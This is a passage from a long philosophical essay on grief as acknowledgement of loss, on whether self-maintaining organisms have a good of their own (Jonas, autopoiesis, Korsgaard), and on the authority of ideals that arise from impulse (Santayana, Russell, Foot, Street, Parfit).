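2. We judge an acknowledgement by whether it fits the facts, and how it feels is irrelevant to that.
3. So the unpleasantness of grief gives a mourner no reason to avoid it.

Jollimore's view is stronger than the claim that grief is worth the pain, because he holds that the pain is part of acknowledging the loss. A mourner therefore can't have the acknowledgement without the pain, whereas a patient who puts up with an injection for its benefits would prefer a painless one.

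Hookom considers the objection that some painful mental states, such as the discomfort of holding contradictory beliefs, give us a reason to avoid them because of how they feel. He answers that the contradiction is the reason to change one's mind, and that the discomfort adds nothing to it. He also accepts that the argument fails if, as James would say, no emotion can be a form of knowledge.

The objection that grief may be appropriate *as grief* but bad *as pain* seems more damaging. Hookom replies that nobody has pain in general, only particular pains such as grief or toothache, so someone who makes this objection can no longer claim that each particular pain is bad in itself. But the objection doesn't depend on that claim. A widow's grief can be a fully appropriate response to the death, and its painfulness can still be a reason to wish that it hurt less, even if she has a better reason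 to go on feeling it. The third step therefore seems too strong, because the argument supports a reason for keeping the pain but doesn't show that there is no reason against it.

Melissa also treats Bob as replaceable, which would be a failure to understand friendship even if she cried all night. A woman who can't feel grief might never think of replacing her friend, and might visit his mother every week and give up a holiday to finish the book he was writing. She would seem to understand a great deal about what she had lost. She may still be missing something, and she may mind missing it. James quotes a patient who could see that her children were growing up handsome and healthy but felt no delight in them, and who called her life a torture because of it.

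Marušić's experience raises a further difficulty, because he no longer feels the pain but still seems to know what he lost. Hookom's wording allows for this, since he counts *having felt* grief, as well as feeling it now, as part of the knowledge. If he is right, the reason to keep the pain weakens with time. A widow who took the pill on the morning of the funeral might never fully learn what had happened to her, but she would already know if she took it two years later because she still couldn't sleep.

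## Value and the self-maintenance of living things

A tomato plant presumably wants nothing and feels nothing, but most people would say that two weeks without water is bad for the plant, and not just for the owner who will miss the tomatoes. Some philosophers and biologists take this judgment seriously. They think that things went well or badly for organisms long before any organism wanted anything, and that desire evolved later, as one way for animals to pursue what was already good for them. If they are right, the constitution claim is mistaken about where value begins.

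### Striving and metabolism

In the third part of the *Ethics*, Spinoza argues that each thing strives, as far as it can, to keep itself in existence, and he traces appetite to this striving. He reasons that a thing's definition states what the thing is and contains nothing that would destroy it, so only something outside the thing can destroy it, and the thing opposes whatever could. He also concludes that this striving is the thing's actual essence.

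A lit candle is a problem for the argument because it burns itself out without outside interference. Spinoza could reply that the flame is external to the wax, much as he blames suicide on external causes that have overpowered the person. But if "external" ends up meaning "whatever tends to destroy the thing", the conclusion is true by definition and tells us little. The argument also applies to a pebble, which resists a hammer up to a point, but hardly anyone thinks that being smashed is bad for the pebble.

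In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas argues that metabolism makes an organism's own existence a concern to it. A stone remains the same stone by keeping the same matter, and doesn't have to do anything. An organism keeps its form only by replacing its matter, and dies if the exchange stops. An engine also takes in fuel and gives off waste, but the fuel doesn't become part of the engine, as food becomes part of an animal. An organism therefore has to work to keep existing, and it can fail. Jonas attributes at least a faint inner life to even the simplest organisms.

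A bacterium has to keep taking in matter and energy to survive. But this doesn't imply that it feels anything, and if it feels nothing, it is unclear what the word "concern" adds to the fact that the bacterium will die if it stops.

### How a part comes to have a function

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word *autopoiesis* for the process by which a living system continually produces the parts that produce it. In a cell, for example, enzymes help make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to work. Maturana and Varela called living systems purposeless and held that purposes existed only in an observer's description. Varela later changed his mind and sided with Jonas in a 2002 paper with Andreas Weber.

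Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) try to derive purposes and norms from this kind of circular organisation without assuming any inner life. They are responding to a problem about biological function. Most philosophers of biology say that the function of a heart is whatever past hearts did that led natural selection to favour them. This explains why pumping is a heart's function and thumping isn't. But it makes function depend on ancestry, so if a freak accident assembled a rabbit out of loose molecules, its heart would have no function, even though it pumped blood and kept the rabbit alive. Other theories define function only by what a part does now, which makes it difficult to distinguish a real function from a lucky side effect.

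On the organisational account, a part's function is what it contributes to the system that maintains it. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. In some systems, a process helps to maintain the conditions that it needs in order to continue. The heart pumps blood, and without that blood the heart itself would die.
2. In such a system, what a process does helps to explain why it is there.
3. The system has to behave in certain ways or it will cease to exist. These conditions of its existence are therefore norms for its activity.
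4. If different parts make different contributions to keeping the system going, each part's contribution is its function.

On this view, a weak heart falls short of a standard that doctors did not invent. The heart of a rabbit that came into existence by accident also has a function, because it keeps the rabbit alive and the rabbit keeps the heart alive.

### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. As it swims, receptors on its surface bind molecules of certain sugars, and a chain of proteins inside the cell compares the present sugar level with the level a few seconds earlier. If the level is rising, the bacterium tumbles less often, so its runs towards the sugar last longer than its runs away from it, and on average it moves towards higher concentrations.

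One could describe all this in full chemical detail without using the word "good". The bacterium's attraction to the sugar can't be what makes the sugar good for it, because even a single cell can be attracted to things that don't benefit it and ignore things that would. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that these bacteria swim towards some chemicals that they can't use as food. Mutants that had lost the ability to break down the sugar galactose still swam towards it, while normal bacteria ignored some substances that would have fed them.

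Metabolism makes it possible for something to be good for a bacterium. A normal bacterium breaks down galactose and uses the energy to repair its membrane and rebuild its enzymes, its filaments and the receptors that detected the sugar. The galactose helps to maintain the organisation that is the bacterium. The same molecule does nothing to maintain the mutant. Evan Thompson makes a similar point in *Mind in Life* (2007), where he argues that sucrose is food only in relation to an organism that can live on it.

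The fact that a bacterium produces itself explains how sugar can be good for it, but not how one condition can be better for it than another, since a cell either keeps producing itself or doesn't. Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that for conditions to be better or worse for a system, it also has to register whether it is nearing the limits of its survival, and respond. *E. coli* does this only in part when it swims, because its receptors mostly detect what is in the water, not how well fed the cell is.

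### Korsgaard on functional and final good

The sugar is a *functional good* for the bacterium, meaning that it enables the bacterium to do what it is organised to do. A *final good* is worth having or pursuing for its own sake. Korsgaard, in *Animal Selves and the Good*, asks why we use the word "good" for both. A sharp knife is good because it cuts well. But a happy life isn't for anything, so it is hard to see what standard we apply when we call it good. She answers with an argument that starts from knives and ends with animals:

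1. Whatever maintains a thing's ability to perform its function is functionally good for it, as a whetstone is for a knife.
2. The function of an organism is to keep itself and its kind in existence. Rain and sunshine are therefore functionally good for plants.
3. An animal does this partly by perceiving its surroundings and acting on what it perceives. For that to work, things that serve it must generally strike it as attractive, and things that threaten it as aversive.
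4. So the animal experiences its own condition as good or bad, and makes its functional good the end of its actions.
5. For the animal, then, that functional good is also a final good.

The second step does not require a designer, because an organism can have a function, or characteristic way of working, even if nobody made it for a purpose. In *The Human Good*, Korsgaard distinguishes a thing's purpose, which is what it does, from its function, which is how it does it. A radio's purpose may be to broadcast music, but its function is to make electromagnetic waves audible.

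In *The Origin of the Good and Our Animal Nature*, Korsgaard (2020) rejects an obvious alternative to the last step, that consciousness brings in a new kind of good, pleasure, which has nothing to do with functioning. She compares two deluded people. One believes that his friends love him when they despise him, and most of us would not want his life however pleasant it felt. The other believes that everyone despises him and that his work is useless, when in fact people love him and his work does enormous good. His life doesn't seem to have gone well for him either. Korsgaard concludes that a final good requires both a good condition and a creature that can experience it as good.

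This view reverses the constitution claim for functional value, since water is functionally good for a dehydrated dog whether or not the dog is thirsty. It keeps part of the claim, though, because thirst helps make water something for the dog to seek. The view also offers a standard for correcting desires that doesn't come from other desires, which Railton and other defenders of idealisation had trouble finding. Cigarettes are bad for a smoker because they damage his lungs, even if he is fully informed and still wants them.

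The last step is the weakest, because the fact that an animal pursues something for its own sake doesn't show that the thing is *worth* pursuing. Korsgaard answers that when we call something finally good for a creature, we judge by empathy, looking at the creature's condition as the creature has to look at it. On that reading the step is sound, but it shows only what is good from the animal's point of view.

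### What changed in 2025

In *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, part of a book in progress that she presented in 2025, Korsgaard holds that the good, and with it all value, came into existence with life. Her earlier papers said that *final* good arrived with animals. The two claims are compatible if plants and bacteria have only functional goods. But the claim that good began with life is hard to reconcile with her *Précis of fellow creatures*, published in 2022. There she answers the charge that biological functions are unscientific by saying that an organism's function exists from its own point of view, which came into being as conscious selves evolved. If so, the first land plants had no functions, and rain wasn't good for them. To hold that good began with life, she needs functions that don't depend on a point of view, such as those that Mossio and colleagues describe.

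Korsgaard has held throughout that a thing is good only insofar as it is good for someone. She opened her 2013 lectures, *The Natural History of the Good*, with a remark to that effect by the jurist Samuel Pufendorf, and she defends the idea against Moore in the 2025 selections. Moore thought that "good for her" could mean only that she has something good, or that it is good that she has it. Korsgaard replies that if a carrot were simply a good thing to have, it would be as good for a cat as for a rabbit.

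Her account has changed since the earlier papers, in which the attraction an animal feels turned a functional good into a final one. In 2025, she puts being good for someone first in the order of explanation, but holds that it has no bearing on how anyone should act until an agent sees it as worth bringing about. For example, a steady aim is good for a would-be assassin, but nobody need help him acquire one. In some places she counts any creature that sees things as worth aiming at as such an agent, and elsewhere she requires conviction after reflection, which a rabbit presumably can't have.

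"Valence" has also shifted in meaning. In the earlier papers it described how animals perceive things, as welcome or unwelcome. In 2025 Korsgaard uses it for the positive nature of the good and the negative nature of the bad, and she lists both valence and the bad among the problems she will take up at the end of the book. Her brief account of badness mirrors her account of goodness. Agents judge a thing bad when they think they should change it, get rid of it or avoid it. This explains what the judgement is for, but not what makes a thing bad for a creature. Badness could be only an obstacle to good functioning, or something more.

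### A candle flame and a tomato plant

A candle flame also maintains itself. Mossio and colleagues describe how it keeps the temperature high enough for combustion, vaporises wax, and creates an air current that brings in oxygen. It also meets Jonas's condition of keeping its form while its matter changes. So if self-maintenance is enough for a thing to have a good, a candle flame has one, and a draught is bad for it.

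Mossio and colleagues accept that a flame has norms, since it would go out if it behaved differently, but deny that anything in it has a function. They say that a flame makes only one contribution to its own maintenance, while an organism has parts that contribute in different ways. This distinction isn't very convincing, because they have just listed three things that the flame does.

A better reply is that a cell makes its own membrane, whereas a flame doesn't make its wick or wax. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) separates two kinds of closure. Candles and tornadoes have a closure of processes, in which each process helps another to occur. They don't necessarily have a closure of constraints, in which the structures that channel the processes, such as membranes, also depend on one another for their upkeep. *Life as Plasmas* (2026)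 treats this second kind as the step "from a flame to a cell". The 2024 paper adds that constraints also change over longer periods and so are processes too, which makes the boundary less sharp. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that agency, at least, requires a system that produces the constraints through which it goes on acting, and that persistence or a flow of energy isn't enough.

These replies give good reasons to deny that a flame's parts have functions. But those reasons depend on cells being organised more elaborately than flames, and it isn't obvious why more elaborate self-maintenance should give a thing a stake in its own survival when simpler self-maintenance doesn't.

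The tomato plant builds its own leaves and roots and closes its pores when water is short, so it passes the test that the flame fails. A sceptic will say that drought is bad for the plant only in the sense that damp is bad for a car. Korsgaard's best answer is that a car's good is a projection of its owner's. Nothing can benefit a car without being useful to some driver, but a gardener's fertiliser can benefit weeds she doesn't want. This shows that a weed has a functional good that doesn't depend on human purposes. It is much more doubtful that this good gives the gardener any reason to spare the weed. Korsgaard calls a plant a "Something" and an animal a "Someone", and says that a plant has no point of view from which its death could be unwelcome.

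### Sweetness without sugar

In 1950 the psychologists Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby reported that hungry rats would drink saccharin solution eagerly and learn to run a maze for it, although it gave them no calories. These rats look like a counterexample to the claim that animals are attracted to whatever is good for them.

Korsgaard expects such cases. Human beings evolved to stock up on salt and fat before lean times. Where lean times never come, she says, the cravings don't serve our functional good, and satisfying them doesn't serve our final good either. The rat's taste for sweetness is similar, since most sweet things in the wild contain sugar. In 2008 Ivan de Araujo and colleagues tested mice that lacked a protein needed for tasting sweetness. The mice still learned to prefer a spout that had given them sugar water, but not one that had given them the sweetener sucralose, so they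 were detecting the calories by some means other than taste. Their preference followed nutrition more closely than taste alone would allow, as Korsgaard's third step would predict.

But suppose the rat has plenty of food and sips saccharin because it likes the taste. Korsgaard says that pleasure in the wrong things is no part of a creature's good, which seems too severe for a harmless treat. She could say that enjoying tastes is part of how a healthy rat lives, just as she counts fine wine as valuable for human beings because of what we can appreciate in it. That would be more believable, but then the wine and the saccharin seem to be good because someone enjoys them, and whether they help anyone survive hardly matters.

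### The salmon that spawns and dies

A sockeye salmon stops eating when it leaves the sea. It swims upriver, spawns, and dies within days or weeks as its body breaks down. In 1961 O. H. Robertson reported that castrating young kokanee, a form of sockeye that lives in lakes, prolonged their lives, in some cases to about twice the usual span. If the good of an organism is to keep itself in existence, castration greatly benefited these fish.

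Aristotle and Korsgaard would object that the function of an organism includes reproduction. Organisational theorists have to extend their account to say this, because spawning does nothing to maintain the salmon. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, do so by treating parent and offspring as stages of a single, longer-lasting, self-maintaining organisation. The same difficulty arises with cells in the body. As a human embryo develops, the cells between its fingers destroy themselves, and the machinery they use to do this doesn't maintain them. Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, argues that the organisational account can give such machinery a function only if it allows a trait to have a function either for the system it belongs to or for other systems of the same type.

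These extensions can explain why spawning is a function, but they don't show that it is good *for the salmon*, since a longer-lasting organisation that includes a thousand young fish is not the same thing as the dying parent. Korsgaard's theory can explain how spawning could be good for the individual. She says that she may be bound to age but isn't disposed to seek ageing as an end, so it needn't be part of her good even if it serves her species. A salmon does seek to spawn. If it feels anything like attraction to the spawning ground, then spawning can be a final good for it even though it dies as a result, as when a man dies rescuing his child from a fire. This is the most plausible account of the salmon, but it relies on what the salmon is drawn to, because the requirement of self-maintenance on its own would favour castration over spawning.

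### Pain that protects nothing

A woman injures her back, the injury heals, and four years later her back still burns every day. Pain usually protects the body, and on Korsgaard's theory an animal learns from unpleasant experiences that something is wrong. But this woman no longer has an injury for the pain to signal. If pain were bad only because of the damage it signals, her pain would be no worse than a false alarm.

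Korsgaard has two good replies. One is that the pain itself stops the woman from functioning well, because she can't sleep, sit through a film or concentrate at work. The other is that a creature's conscious state is part of its condition as well as a perception of it. Korsgaard writes in her handout that a good conscious state is "constitutive of your good condition". The woman's nervous system is malfunctioning because it keeps producing pain after her back has healed, so she is still in a bad condition.

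Like the woman with the burning back, a man who has lost all feeling in one foot has a malfunctioning nervous system. His malfunction is probably more dangerous, since he could walk on an infected cut for days without noticing. Yet most people would much rather have the numb foot. How the pain feels, or how much the woman wants it to stop, easily explains this preference, while the degree of malfunction and the threat to survival do not. Korsgaard can include the unpleasantness of pain in her idea of good functioning, since she says that how an animal experiences its own condition matters. But then she needs that unpleasantness to say how badly the woman is functioning, so she can't use the functioning to explain why the unpleasantness is bad.

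### Whether the norms justify anything

Mossio and colleagues claim to have found a criterion in nature for what a system is "supposed" to do. The criterion is conditional, because a bacterium must take in sugar only if it is to survive. A rumour must likewise interest people if it is to spread, but this gives nobody a reason to spread it. By Hume's argument about "is" and "ought", we can't conclude that there is a reason for the bacterium to have sugar without a further premise about the value of its survival.

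Holt finds such a premise in an earlier organisational account by Peter McLaughlin. She argues that the account rests on a judgement that persistence is the only good and the only goal of living systems, and she doubts that a theory based on this judgement counts as naturalistic. Mossio and colleagues can avoid her objection by making the weaker claim that the organisation of a heart determines whether it is working, without implying that it ought to work. The rules of chess could serve as a model, since they determine whether a move is legal without giving anyone a reason to play. The weaker claim is enough for biology, but it would mean that biological norms describe how a system persists and don't justify anything.

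Korsgaard wants more than this, and she doesn't expect to get it from biology alone. In the 2025 selections, she says that there is no such thing as what should happen, only what we should do. In her book *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she argues that each of us treats what is good for us as good absolutely, or good from everyone's point of view, and that we have no ground for refusing to treat the good of other animals the same way. *Book Review* (2020), a review of the book in *Mind* by a Kantian who shares her concern for animals, calls the first part of this argument a bootstrapping move. If someone asks why something that is good for her should be part of everyone's good, Korsgaard answers that there is no further reason, and the reviewer thinks this hardly counts as giving a reason.

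Every justification has to stop somewhere, and Korsgaard can fairly say that people couldn't act at all without treating some of their ends as mattering. Her appeal to consistency is also persuasive for dogs, but it needs a limit. A vet who gives antibiotics to a dog with an infected paw saves one self-maintaining organism by destroying millions of others, and hardly anyone thinks she should hesitate for their sake. If the vet ought to help the dog simply because things can be good or bad for it, she has the same reason to help the bacteria. Korsgaard would exclude the bacteria because they have no point of view, whereas the dog does have one, and it whimpers and holds up its paw because the infection hurts.

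## What authority ideals have if they come from impulse

A man is dividing his late mother's savings with his sister, who lives abroad and doesn't know that one of the accounts exists. It holds £8,000, and he could keep all of it without any risk. He feels uneasy and tells her. If the origin claim is true of his sense of justice, it grew out of impulses such as affection, a child's fury at getting the smaller slice, and the dread of being despised. Now suppose he had felt none of these. A sceptic could argue that he would then have had no reason to share the money:

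1. An ideal such as justice gets its hold on people from their impulses.
2. An impulse has no authority over someone who lacks it.
3. So justice has no authority over someone who lacks the impulses behind it.

Justice may have *internal* authority over people who share the impulses behind it, such as the brother who feels uneasy, even if it has no *external* authority over people who don't. Sceptics sometimes conclude from the lack of external authority that justice has no authority over anyone, but that doesn't follow.

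The first step is plausible if "hold" means the power to motivate people. But disgust motivates people to throw out old chicken, and the flatmate who can't smell it still has a reason not to eat it. The sceptic's conclusion follows only if "hold" means whatever gives people a reason, and then the first step already contains the claim about authority. The conclusion also applies to fewer people than it might seem. The brother might be too tired after the funeral to feel anything when he opens the bank statement, yet still have a standing desire to treat his sister fairly.

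"Authority" usually means more than good advice. Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, points out that a philosophy professor can give any student good reasons to study logic, but can *require* it only of students in her own department, who won't get a degree without it. Hobbes and the jurist Samuel Pufendorf likewise held that moral rules were sensible in any case, but that only a lawgiver with the power to punish could make them obligatory. The brother has no such lawgiver to fear, since nobody will find out about the account.

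### A compromise between impulses

Santayana thought an ideal with no connection to any creature's demands would not be good. He therefore had to explain how an ideal that comes from impulses could overrule an impulse. He borrowed an example from Darwin, who imagined a swallow torn between feeding her chicks and migrating. While the chicks are out of sight, she flies south. Once she arrives, the urge to migrate is gone, and if she had a human memory, she would feel agonies of remorse as she pictured the chicks dying of cold and hunger.

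Santayana thinks a swallow who felt this remorse would be condemning one impulse only because another had lasted longer. Her urge to migrate was just as natural, and acting on it brought real satisfaction. If she could reason, she would consider both impulses together and look for a compromise, perhaps leaving three weeks later. Neither impulse originally aimed at this compromise, but all its power to move her comes from them. Santayana thinks it has authority over each impulse because it takes both into account and involves only the sacrifices needed to harmonize them.

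He concedes that this authority is internal. He says the grammar of one language is no less valid because other languages don't share it. He also thinks no two people have exactly the same perfect morality.

This is a good account of how a person can be wrong by her own standards. If the brother wants the £8,000 but also wants to stay close to his sister, he can see that he would lose more than he gained by keeping the money. The account works less well between people, because the sister's wish for her half is not one of his impulses. Santayana connects her interest to his in two ways. Sympathy can make her interest one of his, and if it doesn't, other people's demands will still get in his way, so he does better to cooperate. But Santayana admits that justice would not restrain an impulse that could get everything it wanted by itself. The sister can't resist a theft she knows nothing about,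 so if her brother also lacks sympathy, Santayana can give him little reason to hand over her half.

### Russell gives up the absolute good

Moore and the young Russell believed that good has external authority and that things are good or bad whatever anyone feels about them. Russell argued that otherwise nobody could reason with anyone about right and wrong. If one man likes oysters and another doesn't, we don't think either is mistaken, but if one approves of an act and the other condemns it, we think one of them is. Santayana replied in *Winds of Doctrine* that this was a reason for keeping our prejudices so that we could go on quarrelling about them. He compared goodness to the power to intoxicate. Whiskey really is more intoxicating than coffee for human bodies, he wrote, but it doesn't follow that whiskey "stands dead drunk in its bottle".

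Santayana also turned Russell's complaint against Russell's own view. He argued that a desire can be wrong because it can conflict with the wider interests of the person who has it. If good had nothing to do with anyone's interests, moralists would have no standard to appeal to and could only shout. This reply is fair when someone's desire conflicts with his own interests. When two people's interests differ fundamentally, however, Santayana's view leaves them with no common standard either. He accepted this and recommended chivalry, which meant fighting one's enemies without calling them vile or irrational.

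Ruja thinks the most telling criticism was a different one, that Russell had separated value from the human will so thoroughly that he couldn't explain why anyone should bring the good into existence. An absolute good would have external authority in name only, since the brother could agree that honesty was absolutely good and still ask what that had to do with him.

Russell did not change his mind at once. In September 1911, a month after Santayana's criticisms first appeared in a journal, he wrote to Lady Ottoline Morrell that he didn't think Santayana's ethics could be right, "but it is hard to feel sure". In a later memoir he again credited *Winds of Doctrine* with the change, though he said he had never managed to be "as bland and comfortable about it" as Santayana. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Moral Philosophy* finds this puzzling, because the book contains more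 sneers than arguments. The First World War seems to have strengthened Russell's new view. In 1915 he wrote that ethical notions were "chiefly useful as an excuse for murder". As the entry points out, the cruelty of people who believe in absolute good might be a reason to wish they didn't, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

Russell gave a better argument in *Is there an absolute good?*, a paper probably from 1922. He argued that when we approve of various things, we notice that our feelings about them are alike and mistake this likeness for a property the things share, which we call "good". Since there is no such property, every judgement that something is good is false, in the same way as "the present King of France is bald". Russell saw no need to assume a further property, because people's judgements of good and bad follow their feelings of approval and disapproval, and these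 feelings already explain how people act. A realist can reply that this explains why people judge as they do, but not whether the brother *should* share the money.

Russell soon preferred the view that moral judgements express wishes about what everyone should desire. He used this view in *Science and Ethics*, a 1935 chapter, to explain why some ideals seem to have more than personal authority. A burglar will rarely persuade people that he is doing them good, but a philosopher who values truth and beauty wants things that everyone can enjoy. He can therefore hope that others will agree, and can come to believe that what he wants has value beyond himself.

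In *Human Society in Ethics and Politics* (1954), Russell defined good as the satisfaction of desire and ranked desires by whether they could be satisfied together, which is close to Santayana's ideal of harmony. He saw that this judges desires only as means. On this view, hatred is bad because it prevents other satisfactions, and a hatred that frustrated nobody would not be bad. Russell never became comfortable with such results. He wrote that he could not refute the arguments for the subjectivity of values, but could not believe that the only thing wrong with wanton cruelty was that he disliked it.

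### Korsgaard on stepping back

Korsgaard begins with what she calls the normative question, which people ask when doing the right thing would mean giving up something they love. The satirist Bernard Mandeville suggested that politicians invented virtue to control people. Korsgaard thinks this might be a reasonable explanation of how moral practices began, but that nobody who believed it would give up what she most wanted for the sake of those practices. An answer to the normative question has to justify morality's claims to the person making the sacrifice.

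Her own answer differs from a view she calls "reflective endorsement" and attributes to Hume, Mill and Bernard Williams. They explain why human nature makes us feel bound by morality, and then ask whether accepting its claims is good for us overall. Korsgaard also relies on reflection, but she thinks that each person has to test her own impulses as she decides what to do, and that the test gets its authority from her own will. The argument runs roughly like this:

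1. A person who feels an impulse can step back and ask whether to act on it. The strength of the impulse doesn't settle the question.
2. To settle it, she needs a reason, and she finds one by asking whether acting on the impulse fits some conception of herself that she values, such as being a nurse or a good sister.
3. Such conceptions matter to her because she is the kind of creature that needs reasons in order to act. If she values any of them, she has to value being that kind of creature. Korsgaard calls this valuing her own humanity.
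4. If she values humanity in herself, she has to value it in other people too.

If this argument works, justice has authority over the brother even when he feels nothing for his sister, because anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to justice.

The regress objection is that if an impulse needs endorsement to have authority, the endorsement seems to need a source of authority too. A further endorsement would raise the same question. If the series ends with an attitude that nobody has endorsed, then attitudes can have authority without endorsement, and the original impulse might have had it. If the series ends with a fact about what is worth endorsing, then the realist is right.

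Korsgaard thinks the series stops at the third step, because a person who wonders whether to value her capacity to act for reasons is already exercising that capacity. But using something doesn't commit a person to valuing it. For example, a man can use his phone to cancel his phone contract. Korsgaard can fairly point out that realists face a similar regress about their independent facts.

G. A. Cohen raised a related worry in his reply to Korsgaard's lectures: if a person's own will makes the laws that bind him, he can also repeal them. Someone who vows one night to give up sugar, for example, can release himself from the vow the next morning. Korsgaard would answer that he can do this only for a reason he is prepared to endorse. This requirement gives his vow some authority over a passing craving, but little over a settled change of mind.

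### Authority for those who care

Philippa Foot made a simpler argument in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). Kant had distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which depend on what a person wants, from categorical ones, which don't. "You should take the 8.15 train" is hypothetical, and a friend will withdraw it on learning that the person isn't going anywhere. But if a brother doesn't care about being fair, nobody withdraws "You should share the money with your sister" for that reason.

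Foot replied that the rules of etiquette are like this too. They require someone who receives an invitation written in the third person to answer in the third person, even if he thinks the custom silly. But it doesn't follow that he has any reason to obey. Foot thought philosophers had shown only that moral rules, like rules of etiquette, *apply* to people who don't care about them. She found nothing to support the belief that they also give such people reasons. A brother who keeps the money and doesn't care is unjust, but Foot thought he need not be irrational, because he may not be defeating any purpose of his own.

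Foot did not think this made morality selfish or flimsy. In her view, people can care about justice for its own sake, and those who do have a reason to act justly that doesn't depend on any reward. She compared them to volunteers fighting for liberty and against oppression. She later abandoned the view, and in *Natural Goodness* (2001) she treated injustice as a defect in a human being, much as weak roots are a defect in an oak. That again raises the question of whether anyone needs to care about being a good specimen.

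Street, a constructivist, extends Foot's early position from morality to all reasons, deriving them from what a person already values. She agrees with Korsgaard that people create reasons by valuing things, but denies that valuing as such commits anyone to morality. In her view, the regress ends because nobody can step outside all their values at once. Someone who tried would have no standard left for deciding what to do.

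On her view, the brother may still have a reason he hasn't noticed, like the smoker who values his health. He may, for example, want his children to be able to trust him. Foot could say much the same. Their views differ from ordinary moral opinion only when someone's values really include nothing that supports doing the right thing.

### A perfectly coherent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard described such a person in a discussion of Korsgaard's lectures. His Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer, knows all the relevant facts, and has no values that conflict with this aim. Most people feel sure that he still has a reason not to torture anyone.

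Korsgaard is the only one of the four who could agree, and her agreement would depend on her fourth step. Caligula may value his own power to choose because it is *his*. He understands that his prisoners value theirs too, and this is partly why he enjoys tormenting them. Korsgaard replies that reasons are public, like the meanings of words. On her view, Caligula can't hear a prisoner's cry as mere noise, and in recognising it as the cry of a person he acknowledges a reason to stop. But a chess player can recognise that her opponent has a reason to save his queen and use that knowledge to trap it. Gibbard's example therefore seems to succeed against Korsgaard, because Caligula may be monstrous without contradicting himself.

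Santayana's appeal to harmony would not move a Caligula who has enough soldiers to face little resistance and whose desires already fit together. Santayana would see no point in calling him irrational, and would oppose him as people oppose a flood. Foot can call him cruel and unjust, since those words apply to him whatever he wants, but her 1972 view gives him no reason to stop.

Street openly accepts the same conclusion in an article defending "ideally coherent eccentrics". She argues that people who find it absurd have usually not imagined Caligula in enough detail. They picture a human being, who would probably care about other things that cruelty would damage. According to Suetonius, when the real Caligula's sister Drusilla died, he made it a capital offence to laugh or bathe during the mourning period. A man who could grieve like that had at least one attachment from which an argument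 against cruelty might have started. The ideally coherent Caligula has no such attachment. Street thinks that once we picture a creature so unlike us, it is no longer obvious that he is mistaken about his reasons.

The detail weakens the intuition that Caligula is confused, but it does much less to weaken the intuition that his victims' pain counts against what he is doing. Street can explain the second intuition by saying that we judge from our own standpoint, where their pain matters enormously and gives *us* every reason to stop him. A realist will reply that the pain ought to matter from his standpoint too. Neither side can prove its point by describing Caligula further, because they already agree on everything he thinks and feels.

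### Agony on a Tuesday

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gave an example without victims, in which a man cares about his own pleasures and pains but is indifferent to those on future Tuesdays. He cares equally about every other part of his future. On Monday he would rather have an agonising operation on Tuesday than a much milder one on Wednesday, even though he minds pain as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. He doesn't believe that pain hurts less on Tuesdays, or that someone else will feel it.

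Parfit thought this preference was plainly irrational, since the day of the week is no reason to care less about pain. He later used similar cases against all theories that base reasons on desire. He argued that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony. Those theories imply that a coherent person who doesn't care about future agony has no such reason, so he concluded that they are false.

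The four answers group differently here. Foot can criticise the man, because in 1972 she held that it is irrational to act against one's own advantage as well as against one's ends. Korsgaard can say that he fails to act as a single person over time, since he makes plans on Monday that he will try to escape on Tuesday. Santayana's swallow is a close parallel, and it suggests that on Monday the man should recognise that the aversion he will feel on Tuesday is as real as the one he would feel on Wednesday, and look for a plan that accommodates both. But this assumes he already has some interest in harmony across the whole week.

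Street's defence depends on what the man is like. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains that, on one of her readings, his preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets booking the operation. His earlier selves are then in conflict with his Tuesday self and plot to make it suffer, so he is rather like two people who share a body. Our horror at his choice may be partly moral, as if he had arranged for somebody else to be cut open.

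Alternatively, he may not mind his Tuesday agonies even while he has them. By Street's definition of pain, they are then not pains, so he is not choosing agony. He is no worse off than the patient whose drugs made him enjoy the sensations in his broken leg.

The 2009 reply rejects both options and urges a third. In one possible version of the case, the man screams and struggles through the operation on Tuesday and hates every second, but he never regrets choosing it and would choose it again next week. This version is harder for Street. She counts felt aversion among a person's evaluative attitudes, so his standpoint contains something against the operation on Tuesday but not on Monday. She therefore has to say that on Monday he has no reason to avoid what he knows he will hate.

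A defender of desire-based reasons could avoid this result by counting future aversions as well as present ones. That seems the most sensible amendment, and it also explains why the case feels so much clearer than Caligula's, since the man on Monday is ignoring an aversion of his own. But if future aversions give him reasons whether or not he cares about them now, then at least one principle about reasons holds for him regardless of his present attitudes. Someone could accept this limited realism about a person's own future without accepting that Caligula has a reason to spare his prisoners.

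### Whether an ideal survives its explanation

Learning where an ideal came from can weaken it. A clerk who is deeply loyal to his firm may find out that a consultant designed the staff retreats to stop people from asking for higher pay. His loyalty probably won't survive, and it shouldn't, because he had thought the firm cared about him. Mandeville's story would damage honesty in the same way. But when a hospice nurse learns that her tenderness towards dying patients developed from the impulses that make mammals look after their young, she doesn't discover that her beliefs about her patients were false or that anyone was using her.

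Santayana thought it a serious error to reject an ideal merely because it has natural origins. Any standard a sceptic might use to dismiss it, including the wish to be free of illusions, has natural origins too. This is a strong reply to someone who wants to discard justice but keep his scepticism. However, the same reply works equally well for vengeance and snobbery, which are just as natural. To criticise those, Santayana has to go back to asking how they fit with everything else people want.

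Explaining an ideal's origin can do more to undermine the belief that it binds everyone. If the nurse thinks her compassion makes her aware of a value independent of all attitudes, Street's argument from evolution challenges her grounds for thinking so. She might lose that belief and go on caring for her patients as before. She would lose all reason to live by her ideal only if she stopped valuing it and had no other value that supported it, and learning that it has no external authority doesn't bring about either condition.

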